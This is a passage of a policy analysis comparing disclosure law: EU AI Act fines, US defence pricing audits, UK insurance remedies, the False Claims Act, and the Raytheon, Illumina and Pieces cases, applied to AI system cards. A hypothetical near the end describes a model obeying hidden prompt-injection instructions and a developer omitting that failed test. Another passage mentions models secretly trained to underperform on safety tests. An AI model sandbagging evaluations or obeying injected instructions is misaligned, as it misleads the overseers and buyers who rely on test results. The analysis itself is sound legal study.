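When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must consider commitments the provider made in a code of practice, but the article does not specify a discount. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat such commitments as a possible mitigating factor, which would help a company that generally kept its promises and broke one. Withholding a result from a model report would be harder to excuse, because the company had expressly agreed to include it. The Code also gives the Commission a detailed standard of care, and a signatory that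 ignores it will struggle to deny negligence.

Signing the Code may save a company more by reducing the number of inquiries. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* warns that providers outside the Code may receive more requests for information and more demands for access to their models. A company could give an incomplete answer to any of these requests, and each incomplete answer could bring its own fine. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

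Under SB 53, a developer can limit its liability by promising little. The Code reduces this perverse incentive by requiring all signatories to provide a model report with the same minimum content. But signatories still define much of what counts as acceptable risk in their own frameworks, and companies can choose not to sign.

### The ceilings for a $50 billion company

A provider with annual turnover of $50 billion can be fined up to $1.5 billion for incomplete information about a model and up to $500 million for incomplete information about an AI system. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

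The merger fines were far below their ceilings. The table shows what each fine would be for the $50 billion company at the same share of turnover. The shares are based on turnover in the year before the fine for Facebook and GE, and in the year before the takeover for Sigma-Aldrich.

| Company | Fine | Approximate share of turnover | Same share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | €110 million | 0.44% | $220 million |
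| General Electric | €52 million | 0.05% | $24 million |
| Sigma-Aldrich | €7.5 million | 0.32% | $160 million |

Sigma-Aldrich's fine was only about 0.04% of the whole Merck group's 2020 sales. The Commission has no published formula for these fines, so the figures show the range of past fines but cannot be used to predict the next one.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is three times the maximum under the merger rules. If the Commission imposed the same fraction of the maximum as it did on GE, the company with $50 billion in annual sales would owe about $70 million, or about half a day's sales. At Facebook's fraction, it would owe about $660 million, or nearly five days' sales.

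## Correcting the price afterwards: defence contracts and insurance

The European Commission's fines depend partly on the size of the company that broke the rules, whereas American defence procurement law and British insurance law start from the size of the mistake. When one side of a deal leaves out a fact that would have changed the price, both laws recalculate the deal as if the other side had known it. Neither requires proof of intent to deceive, though a deliberate omission costs much more under both.

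### What a defence contractor has to disclose

When only one company makes a missile, the Pentagon has no rival bids to help it judge whether the price is fair, and it doesn't know the seller's costs. Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA) in 1962 to reduce this disadvantage. The law is now called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute, though contractors still commonly call it TINA.

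A seller covered by the law must submit its "cost or pricing data" and certify that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the data were accurate, complete and current on the day the two sides agreed the price. If they were not, and the government overpaid as a result, lawyers call this *defective pricing*.

DCAA (2025), the agency that audits defence contracts, defines the data that contractors must disclose as all the facts that a prudent buyer or seller would reasonably expect to affect the negotiations significantly. These include suppliers' quotations, trends in labour efficiency, changes in production methods and decisions about whether to make a part or buy it. The definition covers the facts behind a judgement but not the judgement itself. If a contractor forecasts that each missile will take 1,000 hours to assemble, it does not have to certify the forecast, but it must disclose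 that the missiles in the last batch took 800 each. For a system card, the same rule would cover a model's test scores but not the developer's conclusion that the scores are reassuring.

The duty covers information that was reasonably available anywhere in the company, even if the negotiator did not know it. Under this standard, Cruise could not have defended itself by pointing out that the paralegal who drafted its crash report had not heard about the dragging. A contractor also cannot comply by opening its files and leaving officials to find the important information. If it has analysed raw figures that the government cannot analyse for itself, it must hand over the analysis too. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not give a customer a million test transcripts and withhold its own summary of them.

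### The 2026 threshold

The law applies only to contracts above a certain price. Congress has just raised that threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million for defence contracts signed after 30 June 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Older contracts, and generally any later changes to them, keep the lower threshold, so many companies will have to work with both for years.

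Several kinds of deal are exempt at any price, including those with adequate competition and purchases of commercial products. The defence act that raised the threshold also exempted "nontraditional" contractors, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains. These are companies that have had no contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards for at least a year. Most AI developers would probably qualify.

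In August 2026 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg told the Pentagon's buyers to seek "full transparency" into suppliers' costs on deals of $10 million or more, whether or not the law requires certified data, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Directs Broader Contractor Cost and Pricing Transparency*. His memorandum does not extend the duty to certify, which limits the remedy for incomplete data. The standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Price Reduction for Defective Certified Cost or Pricing Data*, allows a price cut for inaccurate data of any kind, but for incomplete data only if the contractor had to certify them. SB 53 does nearly the opposite, excusing some honest misstatements but no missing documents.

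### Audits and the five points

DCAA audits a selection of contracts each year, and contracting officers, the officials who negotiate and sign for the government, can request more. An auditor compares the records the contractor had when it agreed the price with what it submitted. The government has the right to see those records until three years after the final payment, so on a long contract an auditor could be examining a negotiation from more than a decade earlier.

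To recover money, the government has to establish five points:

1. The information at issue is a fact of the kind that the law requires sellers to disclose.
2. Before the two sides settled the price, correct and up-to-date data existed, and the contractor could reasonably have got hold of them.
3. The contractor did not disclose those data, and the government's negotiators did not actually know about them or their significance.
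4. The government relied on the defective data.
5. That reliance raised the price.

Intent and carelessness are not on the list, so a contractor owes the money even if its mistake was honest. But the second point limits liability to information the company already had, so a contractor that never asked another supplier for a quotation has none to disclose. This weakness is small in defence pricing, because contractors have their own reasons to look for cheaper parts. It would be larger in AI safety, because a developer that looks harder for dangerous abilities may find a reason to delay its own product.

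Officials would find the fifth point hard to prove if they had to reconstruct every negotiation. Courts and contract appeals boards have therefore presumed, since at least 1965, that defective data raised the price by the full amount of the error, plus the overhead and profit calculated on it. The contractor can offer evidence to rebut that presumption.

The U.S. Code also bars a contractor from arguing that it was the only supplier and would have got the same price anyway, that the contracting officer should have spotted the problem, that the two sides agreed on a total but not on the price of each item, or that it did not sign the certificate. The contractor can still argue that the government did not rely on the data.

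The ban on the only-supplier argument is the most important, because most of these deals involve no competition, and a monopolist could otherwise excuse almost any omission by pointing to its market power. The rule about the contracting officer only stops a contractor from arguing that the official should have known the information. The claim still fails if the official did know it and understood what it meant for the price. NHTSA penalised Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its written report even though the agency already had the video. A defence contractor in that position could have argued about what the officials understood from the video.

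### A $40 million quotation

Suppose a contractor certifies a $40 million quotation for parts while its purchasing department holds another supplier's quotation of $36 million for the same parts. The contractor adds 10% profit, so the government pays $44 million. With the lower quotation it would have paid $39.6 million.

The contractor owes the difference of $4.4 million, made up of $4 million in cost and $400,000 in profit, even if its negotiators did not know about the lower quotation. It could try to show that the cheaper supplier could not meet the specification, so the second quotation would not have changed the price.

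Interest runs from each overpayment until the contractor repays it, at the rate the Treasury charges on underpaid taxes, compounded daily. At a steady 7% for three years, interest would add about $1.03 million. It starts only when the government pays for goods it has accepted, so advance payments that finance the work do not trigger it.

If the contractor knew its data were defective, it owes a penalty equal to the overpayment, which would bring the total in this example to about $9.8 million.

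Mistakes in the other direction reduce what the contractor owes. Suppose the contractor also understated its labour costs by $1 million, which with profit would have raised the price by $1.1 million. It can subtract that amount as an offset and repay $3.3 million. It must certify that it is entitled to the offset and prove that the correct labour figures were available before the parties agreed the price. It gets no offset for a figure it knew was too low at the time. Offsets can reduce the government's claim to zero, but they cannot entitle the contractor to extra payment.

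An honest contractor therefore ends up roughly where full disclosure would have left it. A contractor that deliberately conceals information keeps $4.4 million if nobody notices and pays back twice that, plus interest, if somebody does. Under this law alone, auditors would have to catch about half of all deliberate omissions to make concealment unprofitable. The government can also seek triple damages for knowing falsehoods under the False Claims Act (Crowell & Moring, 2019).

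### Raytheon

In October 2024 the defence manufacturer Raytheon, a subsidiary of RTX, agreed to pay more than $950 million to settle several investigations. About 40% of that was unrelated to defective pricing, though many accounts give only the total. The table separates the two parts, using figures from the Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*.

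| Matter | What Raytheon agreed to pay | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Defective pricing and double billing | $146.8 million criminal penalty and $428 million civil settlement | About $575 million |
| Bribes in Qatar, and failure to disclose them in export filings | $289 million to the Justice Department and $124.1 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, less $29.9 million credited between them | About $383 million |

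The criminal pricing case concerned two contracts that the Pentagon negotiated for the benefit of a foreign partner, one for Patriot missile systems and one for operating and maintaining a radar. Raytheon admitted that its employees gave the government false information in 2012–2013 and again in 2017–2018 to obtain inflated prices. The government overpaid by $111.2 million, which Raytheon had to return as victim compensation. This counted towards the civil settlement. The repayment and the criminal penalty together came to about 2.3 times the overcharge, a little more than the pricing law would have required for a knowing omission, before interest.

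The civil settlement covered many more contracts, negotiated between 2009 and 2020. Raytheon admitted that it had not disclosed required data on labour and material costs and had earned more profit than the two sides had negotiated. It also admitted billing the same costs twice on another contract. The settlement was the second-largest recovery for procurement fraud under the False Claims Act.

Raytheon received a 25% reduction in the criminal penalty, partly for cooperating, although it was slow to produce documents before March 2022. It also had to accept an outside monitor for three years. The Justice Department sent the company's admissions to the officials who decide whether a contractor may keep bidding for federal work. Exclusion from that work could have cost Raytheon far more than the settlement, much as losing its permits cost Cruise more than its fines.

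Auditors and a former employee both helped uncover the scheme. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts reports in *Raytheon Agrees to Pay Over $950 Million in Connection with Defective Pricing* that DCAA staff noticed signs of irregular conduct during a Truth in Negotiations audit and referred them to investigators. The former employee, Karen Atesoglu, filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2021 and received $4.2 million from the settlement.

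The Raytheon case is good evidence that audits can detect deliberate omissions, but weak evidence that the law deters them. The company was a large contractor and had good reason to expect audits, yet it withheld cost data on contracts spanning more than a decade. The government recovered the money fifteen years after the earliest contract.

### Hindsight and the burden of audits

A contractor has reason to worry about an audit years after the negotiation. By then the auditor may know what the work actually cost, and a good profit can look like evidence of concealment. A contractor that estimated 1,000 hours for a job and then found a faster method might fear losing the savings.

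The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Defective certified cost or pricing data* bars a contracting officer from cutting a price solely because the profit was higher than forecast, or because a problem the contractor had budgeted for never happened. Officials may examine the relationship between profit and cost only if an audit has already shown that the certified data were defective. The contractor should also get a chance to defend its data before the officer decides. The Pentagon kept these protections in *FAR Overhaul*, the simplified rules its buyers have used since 16 March 2026.

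This, together with the cut-off date in the certificate, answers most of the complaint. A contractor that discovers a faster method after agreeing the price keeps the savings. If its engineers had recorded 800-hour jobs before then, the government can ask for the difference without relying on hindsight. A similar cut-off would suit system cards, because an enforcer could judge a card by the results the developer held on release day and ignore what better tests revealed later.

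The complaint is partly justified, because an auditor with years to search may decide that a quotation in somebody's inbox was "reasonably available" when nobody preparing a bid under a deadline would have found it. The law allows some unfairness of this kind because a narrower duty would reward companies for keeping their negotiators ignorant. The unfairness is limited, since an honest contractor loses only the money it would not have earned with full disclosure, plus interest.

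The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss. AIA, the aerospace industry's trade association, argues that officials lack clear guidance on how much data they need, especially when they ask for data outside the certification rules, and that their requests often become too burdensome. Critics of Feinberg's memorandum make a similar point and warn that demands for cost data could drive commercial companies away from defence work.

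Congress has accepted part of this argument by raising the threshold to $10 million. The industry had pressed for a higher threshold for years and would have liked one above $10 million, according to Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Increases the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act (TINA) Threshold*. Audits are also rarer than the complaints might suggest. Muskopf, in an article for the National Contract Management Association, thinks that most defence contractors have probably never had one under this law. But a company has to collect and check its data for every covered contract, audited or not, so having few audits does little to reduce that cost and mainly reduces the chance of catching a company like Raytheon.

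Exempting smaller deals is a sensible compromise when the harm is an overpayment, because the size of a $5 million contract limits how much the government can overpay. But contract size would be a poor guide to which AI safety disclosures to check, since a city could buy access to a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars.

### Reducing an insurance payout

In business insurance, the buyer has the private information. A company insuring its warehouse knows about the old wiring, but the insurer has to set a price without seeing it. Under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, the buyer has a duty of "fair presentation". It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a prudent insurer to ask further questions. What it ought to know includes anything a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed.

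Before the Act took effect in August 2016, an insurer's only remedy for a material omission was to *avoid* the policy, meaning to treat it as if it had never existed. A company that had innocently forgotten to mention a minor fact could lose its whole claim, even if the insurer would only have charged slightly more had it known. Airmic's *The Insurance Act* (2016), a briefing by an association of corporate insurance buyers, describes the end of this rule as one of the Act's main changes.

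The Act replaced this with a set of remedies that depend on what the insurer would have done with the full facts. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payout in proportion:

payout = claim × (premium actually charged ÷ premium that the insurer would have charged)

Suppose a company paid a £60,000 premium, but the insurer would have charged £90,000 had it known about the wiring. A fire then causes a £3 million loss that the policy covers. The company paid two-thirds of the correct premium, so it receives two-thirds of its claim, or £2 million. The table shows what it would receive if the insurer proved something else.

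| What the insurer proves | Result for the £3 million claim |
|---|---|
| The omission was innocent or careless, and it would have charged £90,000 | Pays £2 million |
| The omission was innocent or careless, and it would have excluded fires caused by wiring | Pays nothing if the wiring caused the fire, and £3 million if it did not |
| The omission was innocent or careless, and it would have refused to insure the warehouse | Pays nothing and returns the £60,000 premium |
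| The omission was deliberate or reckless | May pay nothing and keep the premium |

Kingsley Napley's *Out with the old and in with the new* notes that an insurer can still avoid a policy, and so refuse to pay claims, after a policyholder's honest mistake. It can do this if it would not have agreed to any policy had it known the facts, as long as it returns the premium. The firm expects that insurers will often struggle to prove that a breach was deliberate or reckless.

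The insurer has to prove what it would have done, and this is the main difference from the American pricing law, which presumes that the omission raised the price. An insurer facing a £3 million claim has an obvious reason to decide afterwards that it would have charged much more. Weightmans' *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation* warns insurers that policyholders may challenge their pricing and underwriting models. An insurer with a written price list from the time would be much better placed than one relying on an underwriter's memory.

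The American price cut assumes that the government would have bought the missile anyway, for less. The British approach also lets an insurer show that it would have refused the deal or insisted on different terms. An omission about safety often raises the same possibility, because a hospital that learned about a dangerous flaw in an AI system might have wanted restrictions on its use, or might not have bought it at all.

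### Does hiding a fact pay?

The company in the example saved £30,000 on its premium and lost £1 million of its claim, but these amounts balance once the chance of a fire is included. Suppose the insurer's correct premium equals its expected payout, and the only possible loss is a £3 million fire. A £90,000 premium then implies a 3% chance of a fire. By not disclosing the wiring, the company saves £30,000 for certain and accepts a 3% chance of losing £1 million, an average loss of £30,000, so on average it gains nothing from hiding the fact.

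Real premiums also cover the insurer's expenses and profit, so a company could gain slightly, on average, from concealment. A company that hid the wiring deliberately would risk losing the whole claim, which should outweigh that gain if the insurer can prove what the company knew.

Airmic offered its members a different solution. If the insurer agrees to Airmic's sample clause, the policyholder can pay the missing premium after a loss and collect the claim in full. In the example, the company would pay another £30,000 and receive £3 million. This is closer to the deal the two sides would have made with all the facts, and it is much more lenient towards a company that made an honest mistake. But the company would pay the extra £30,000 only if a fire happened, so with a 3% chance of fire it would pay £900 on average. Not disclosing the wiring would therefore save it about £29,100, unless the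 insurer could prove that the omission was deliberate or reckless.

Insurers are also better placed than defence auditors to find omissions. An insurer can investigate a claim before paying it, and a £3 million claim is worth investigating. The Pentagon has usually paid before an auditor looks at the data, and for most contracts no auditor ever does.

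## False safety claims to customers: Illumina and Pieces Technologies

Defence pricing law covers cost data and the Insurance Act covers insurance, so a hospital or agency that buys an AI system because of a false safety claim usually has to rely on more general law. Contract law may let it cancel the purchase, and a consumer-protection regulator can act against the seller even if the seller made an honest mistake. A company that sells to the US government can also owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, but only if it knew its claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

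### When a buyer can cancel

A *misrepresentation* is a false statement of fact that persuades somebody to sign a contract. What the buyer can do about it depends largely on the seller's state of mind. Details vary between American states, but these are the usual rules:

| Kind | What the seller believed | What the buyer can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Honestly and reasonably thought the statement was true | Cancel the contract, if the statement was material |
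| Negligent | Thought it was true but took too little care | Cancel, and recover money lost by relying on it |
| Fraudulent | Knew it was false, or did not care whether it was true | Cancel and recover losses, or keep the product and claim damages |

Suppose a hospital pays $600,000 for software that drafts clinical notes, and another $150,000 to install it. The vendor said serious errors were extremely rare, but they turn out to be common. If the vendor made an honest and reasonable mistake, the hospital can return the software and get its money back, less an amount for its use, but it will often have to bear the installation cost. If the vendor was careless, the hospital can claim the $150,000 too. If the vendor lied, the hospital can instead keep the software and claim the difference in value between the software as promised and as delivered. If the software would have been worth $600,000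 as promised but is worth only $200,000, the difference is $400,000, and a court may add punitive damages.

English law is harder on the seller. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a seller that makes a false statement owes damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This rule would suit AI sales because the developer, not the buyer, holds the test records.

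Contract law generally lets a seller stay silent, with two exceptions that matter for AI. A half-truth counts as a misrepresentation, so a vendor makes a false statement if it presents its good test results as its complete results. A seller must also correct an earlier statement if it learns before the buyer signs that the statement is no longer true.

In practice, buyers often lose these rights. A buyer that keeps using the product for months after discovering the truth may no longer be able to cancel, and a hospital may find it hard to stop using software that its doctors rely on every day. In many contracts, the buyer also agrees that it relied on nothing outside the written document. Such a clause can defeat a claim based on a system card, and some states enforce it between experienced businesses even where the seller lied.

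### What counts as a false claim

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. A claim is a request for payment, such as an invoice. The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 was between about $14,300 and $28,600.

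A bill can be false even if every figure on it is correct. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court considered a clinic that had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, for treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications. A teenage patient had died. The clinic's bills used codes for particular services and kinds of staff, and the court held that such bills can be misleading half-truths if the seller omits its failure to meet an important requirement.

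The court also made materiality harder to prove by requiring more than the government's right to refuse payment. It is evidence of materiality if officials regularly refuse to pay when they discover the same kind of failure, but very strong evidence against it if they knew about this failure and paid anyway.

The Act uses the usual scienter standard for American fraud statutes, so recklessness is enough. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers accused pharmacies of overstating their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes by ignoring widespread discounts. The pharmacies argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. The court unanimously held that scienter depended on what the pharmacies themselves had believed when they submitted the claims, not on a reading their lawyers thought of later.

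OpenAI made a similar argument about ambiguity when the Midas Project accused it of breaking its safety framework. If that had been a False Claims Act case, the important evidence would have been the messages staff sent before the release about what the framework required. An honest but unreasonable belief can be a defence under the Act, but not under California's good-faith exception.

A court can reduce the triple damages to double if a company tells the government everything before any case begins and within 30 days of learning of its violation, and cooperates fully.

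### Illumina

Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million over sequencing systems it sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. The Justice Department alleged in *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that the company knowingly neglected security when it designed, installed and monitored the software, gave its product-security staff too few resources, and did not adequately fix features that created vulnerabilities.

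The department's last allegation, and the most relevant to system cards, was that Illumina falsely told agencies that the software met cybersecurity standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Illumina disputed the allegations and said it settled to avoid further cost and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. No court decided whether the company was liable.

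The department did not need to allege that anyone had hacked a sequencer, and it did not. Under the Act, the government suffers a loss when it pays for a secure machine and receives a less secure one. By the same reasoning, a developer that lied to an agency about its testing could owe damages even if its model never harmed anyone. The amount would be hard to prove, though, because nobody publishes a price for the same product with weaker security.

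A seller violates the False Claims Act through poor engineering only if it also misleads the government about it. Published standards make the deception easier to prove, as "Level 4" did for Cruise's investors. A vaguer claim carries much less risk under the Act unless the agency has written specific safety requirements into the order.

The settlement was one of several in which the department has used the Act to enforce contractors' cybersecurity duties, according to Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider*. The $9.8 million settlement was nearly five times the total Cruise paid to regulators and prosecutors.

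### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Illumina case began with a lawsuit by Erica Lenore, a former director who had managed products already on the market. She sued under the Act's *qui tam* provisions, which let private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Their share is normally 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. Lenore received $1.9 million, or about 19%.

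Defendants have argued that these suits are unconstitutional. In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, agreed in *Zafirov*. She was the first judge to do so, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), and drew on doubts that three Supreme Court justices had raised. She reasoned that whistleblowers act as federal officers and so must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.

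The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously threw out that ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that whistleblowers are not officers because they do not hold a "continuing" position (Seyfarth, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back so that the lower court could consider two other constitutional clauses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). One gives executive power to the president, and the other requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Challengers argue that a private person should not control a lawsuit brought in the government's name. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments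 Clause* notes that similar challenges were pending in two other appeals courts.

If the challengers won, the Justice Department could still bring cases itself, but employees would lose their financial reason to come forward.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals software that summarised patients' charts and drafted clinical notes. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A *hallucination* is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated and alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and that advertising them may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

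WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), citing the agreement, reports that doctors were supposed to use the notes when they treated patients. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces had told hospitals the software did this work for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". A doctor who believed the advertised rate would have had little reason to check a note against the chart.

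The claim would also have been very hard to substantiate. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, testers have to check about 300,000 cases and find none. The figure means little unless the vendor explains what counts as "severe" and whether the 100,000 refers to notes, sentences or something else.

Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement included none, as National Law Review notes. Pieces instead accepted several duties, which Sidley's *Rising AI Enforcement* describes:

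- **In its advertising**, it must define any metric it uses and explain how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye adds that it can have an outside auditor substantiate the figure instead.
- **To current and future customers**, it must disclose known or reasonably knowable harmful uses and misuses. It must also describe the kinds of data and models it used, how staff should be trained, and how users can spot patterns of inaccuracy.
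- **In general**, it must not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products, including how it tested them.

*Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that the duties last for five years, with periodic monitoring by the state. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stood by its hallucination rate. It also said the state could release it from the agreement after one year if the company asked.

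The agreement may have helped hospitals more than a modest fine would have, because it entitled existing customers to information that could help them decide how closely to check the notes. But it refunded no hospital, and a rival considering an equally bold figure in its advertising would have seen that Pieces paid nothing. Texas settled without having to prove that the figure was wrong, which probably explains some of the leniency.

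### Deception without intent

The federal counterpart of the Texas law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and still uses the test for deception from its policy statement (FTC, 1983). Under that test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer does, and likely to mislead a customer who is acting reasonably.

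The company's intentions are not part of the test. In the Seventh Circuit's *Porter & Dietsch, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979), a drugstore chain called Pay'n Save had published a manufacturer's misleading advertisements for weight-loss tablets. The court held the chain liable even though nothing showed that it knew the advertisements were false. The court narrowed the order against Pay'n Save, however, because a company's fault still affects the remedy. The liability ruling rested on a statutory section about food, drugs, devices and cosmetics, but the court also said it was settled more generally that an advertiser's intent to deceive is not an element of the violation.

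Several parts of the FTC's test would apply to AI safety claims:

- The FTC presumes that claims and omissions about safety are material.
- An omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading. A company does not have to disclose every fact that customers would find useful.
- An objective claim is deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for making it, because customers assume that some evidence supports it.
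- Fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

The fine-print rule should worry developers because system cards can run to hundreds of pages and few customers read them. If a product page calls a model "secure against manipulation" and the contrary test results appear deep in the card, the developer may have deceived its customers even though it disclosed the results.

The FTC applied the requirement for evidence to IntelliVision, which advertised facial-recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC found that the software's error rates varied with sex and region of birth. Its December 2024 order barred IntelliVision from making further claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable tests, documented in detail, to support them. According to Sidley, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that a company that uses an ambiguous word like "bias" must be able to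 substantiate every reasonable interpretation of it. A developer that calls a model "aligned" could face the same requirement.

The main weakness is that the FTC normally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive act under Section 5, although it can seek heavy fines if the company later breaks an order. DoNotPay, which had marketed an "AI lawyer", would pay $193,000 under a settlement proposed in the same year.

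### The FTC's proposal on steering

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed extending the idea of deception from what companies claim about their models to the goals they build into them. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns developers that deliberately steer a model away from what its users reasonably expect without telling them. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments (FTC, 2026). Comments closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version.

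The FTC reasons that because developers sell their models as tools for solving problems, customers expect the best answer the technology can give. A model that its developer has secretly trained to distort facts for ideological reasons does not meet that expectation, whatever the motive. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that this reasoning does not cover ordinary hallucinations, because they result from technical limits rather than a deliberate choice. A developer can avoid liability by disclosing clearly and prominently that it steers the model's answers. The FTC gives little guidance on how to do this, but says that a line in the terms of service is not enough.

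The proposal also has a political purpose. President Trump had ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to AI outputs, and the agency suggested that Section 5 overrides such laws where they conflict with it. It cited a Colorado law that can make developers liable for discriminatory results. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the agency's earlier AI cases, which mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

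In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that motive is irrelevant and that customers deserve to know about hidden objectives, but objects that the FTC has not shown what customers expect. Its main evidence is that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. This shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they think the developer trained the model to do. Slogans like "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as promises. He also argues that a developer could obey both Colorado and the FTC by adjusting its model and disclosing the adjustment.

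His strongest objection concerns consistency. The FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and some refusals to produce content, but a customer who gets an answer deliberately weakened for undisclosed safety reasons also hasn't received what they asked for. If hidden steering is deceptive, the FTC needs evidence that customers expect the exempt kind and not the other.

The principle would be useful for safety disclosures if the FTC applied it neutrally. A developer that secretly trained its model to favour its own products, or to do badly on certain safety tests, would be hiding an objective that customers would not expect.

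### A failed test and a federal order

Suppose a developer runs six tests of whether its new model obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents, an attack called *prompt injection*. The model does well on five but obeys the hidden instructions in 12 of 100 attempts on the sixth. The system card presents the five good results as the developer's prompt-injection testing and omits the sixth. A federal agency asks bidders how their models resist such attacks, and the developer submits the card with its bid. It wins a $20 million order and sends 24 monthly invoices.

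SB 53 might not cover this omission, because the test may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but the False Claims Act could. Publishing a system card is not a request for payment. However, in a 1943 case about contractors who rigged their bids, the Supreme Court accepted that fraud in winning a contract can make later requests for payment false. The card is also a half-truth, because it presents five results as if they were all the testing done. The government's case would be much weaker if the card had not mentioned prompt injection, or if officials had found it online and the developer had never used it in the bid.

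Scienter would depend on who knew what. If the evaluators thought the sixth test was valid and dropped it because the result looked bad, the government has a strong case. If they honestly believed the test was broken, *SuperValu* protects them, unless they knew there was a serious risk that they were wrong and went ahead anyway. The case is harder if the evaluators knew about the failure but the sales staff who submitted the card did not. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to find scienter by adding together what different employees knew. That reasoning would protect the developer here, as it might have protected Cruise at a trial.

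Materiality could be a bigger obstacle. Suppose officials learn of the failed test but keep paying for the model because their staff depend on it and no alternative is ready. Under *Escobar*, those payments would be strong evidence that the failure did not matter to them, although some courts accept that an agency may keep paying to avoid disrupting a service. The defence pricing rule bars a contractor from arguing that it was the only supplier, but the False Claims Act has no equivalent. The agency could strengthen its position by stating in advance what failure rate it would accept.

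If the government proved all this, it would still have to show its loss. If it paid $20 million for a service worth $14 million, it lost $6 million, and the developer would owe triple that, $18 million. The 24 invoices would add about $343,000 to $687,000 in penalties. If a court decided the service was worthless to the agency, the damages could reach $60 million. If the developer reported the omission in time, the $18 million could fall to $12 million.

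The same card would probably also have reached private customers. The table shows how the result would vary with the reason for the omission.

| Why the result was missing | Private customer, under contract law | Federal order, under the False Claims Act | FTC or state consumer-protection action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest slip despite reasonable checks | Can cancel | Nothing | Possible, without proof of fault |
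| Carelessness | Can cancel and recover losses | Nothing, unless the carelessness was reckless | Possible, without proof of fault |
| Staff knew that it mattered and left it out | Can cancel and recover losses, or claim damages for fraud | $18 million plus penalties | Possible, with stronger grounds for a severe order |

Concealment would no longer be profitable, on average, once the government caught about a third of such omissions, compared with about half under the defence pricing law. An evaluator who ran the sixth test could help the government catch one. The evaluator's share, usually 15% to 25%, would be $2.7 million to $4.5 million of an $18 million recovery. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations but does not pay them.

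## The US government's contract clause for language models

To win damages under the False Claims Act, the government has to prove that a seller misled it knowingly or recklessly. A newer contract clause, 552.239-7001, gives federal agencies some protection without that proof. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies order from, put the clause into force on 19 October 2026. The clause lets the government test a language model it has bought, stop using it and, in some cases, charge the seller for part of the cost of removing it. It does not lower the price if the seller left out an evaluation.

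### From an executive order to a contract

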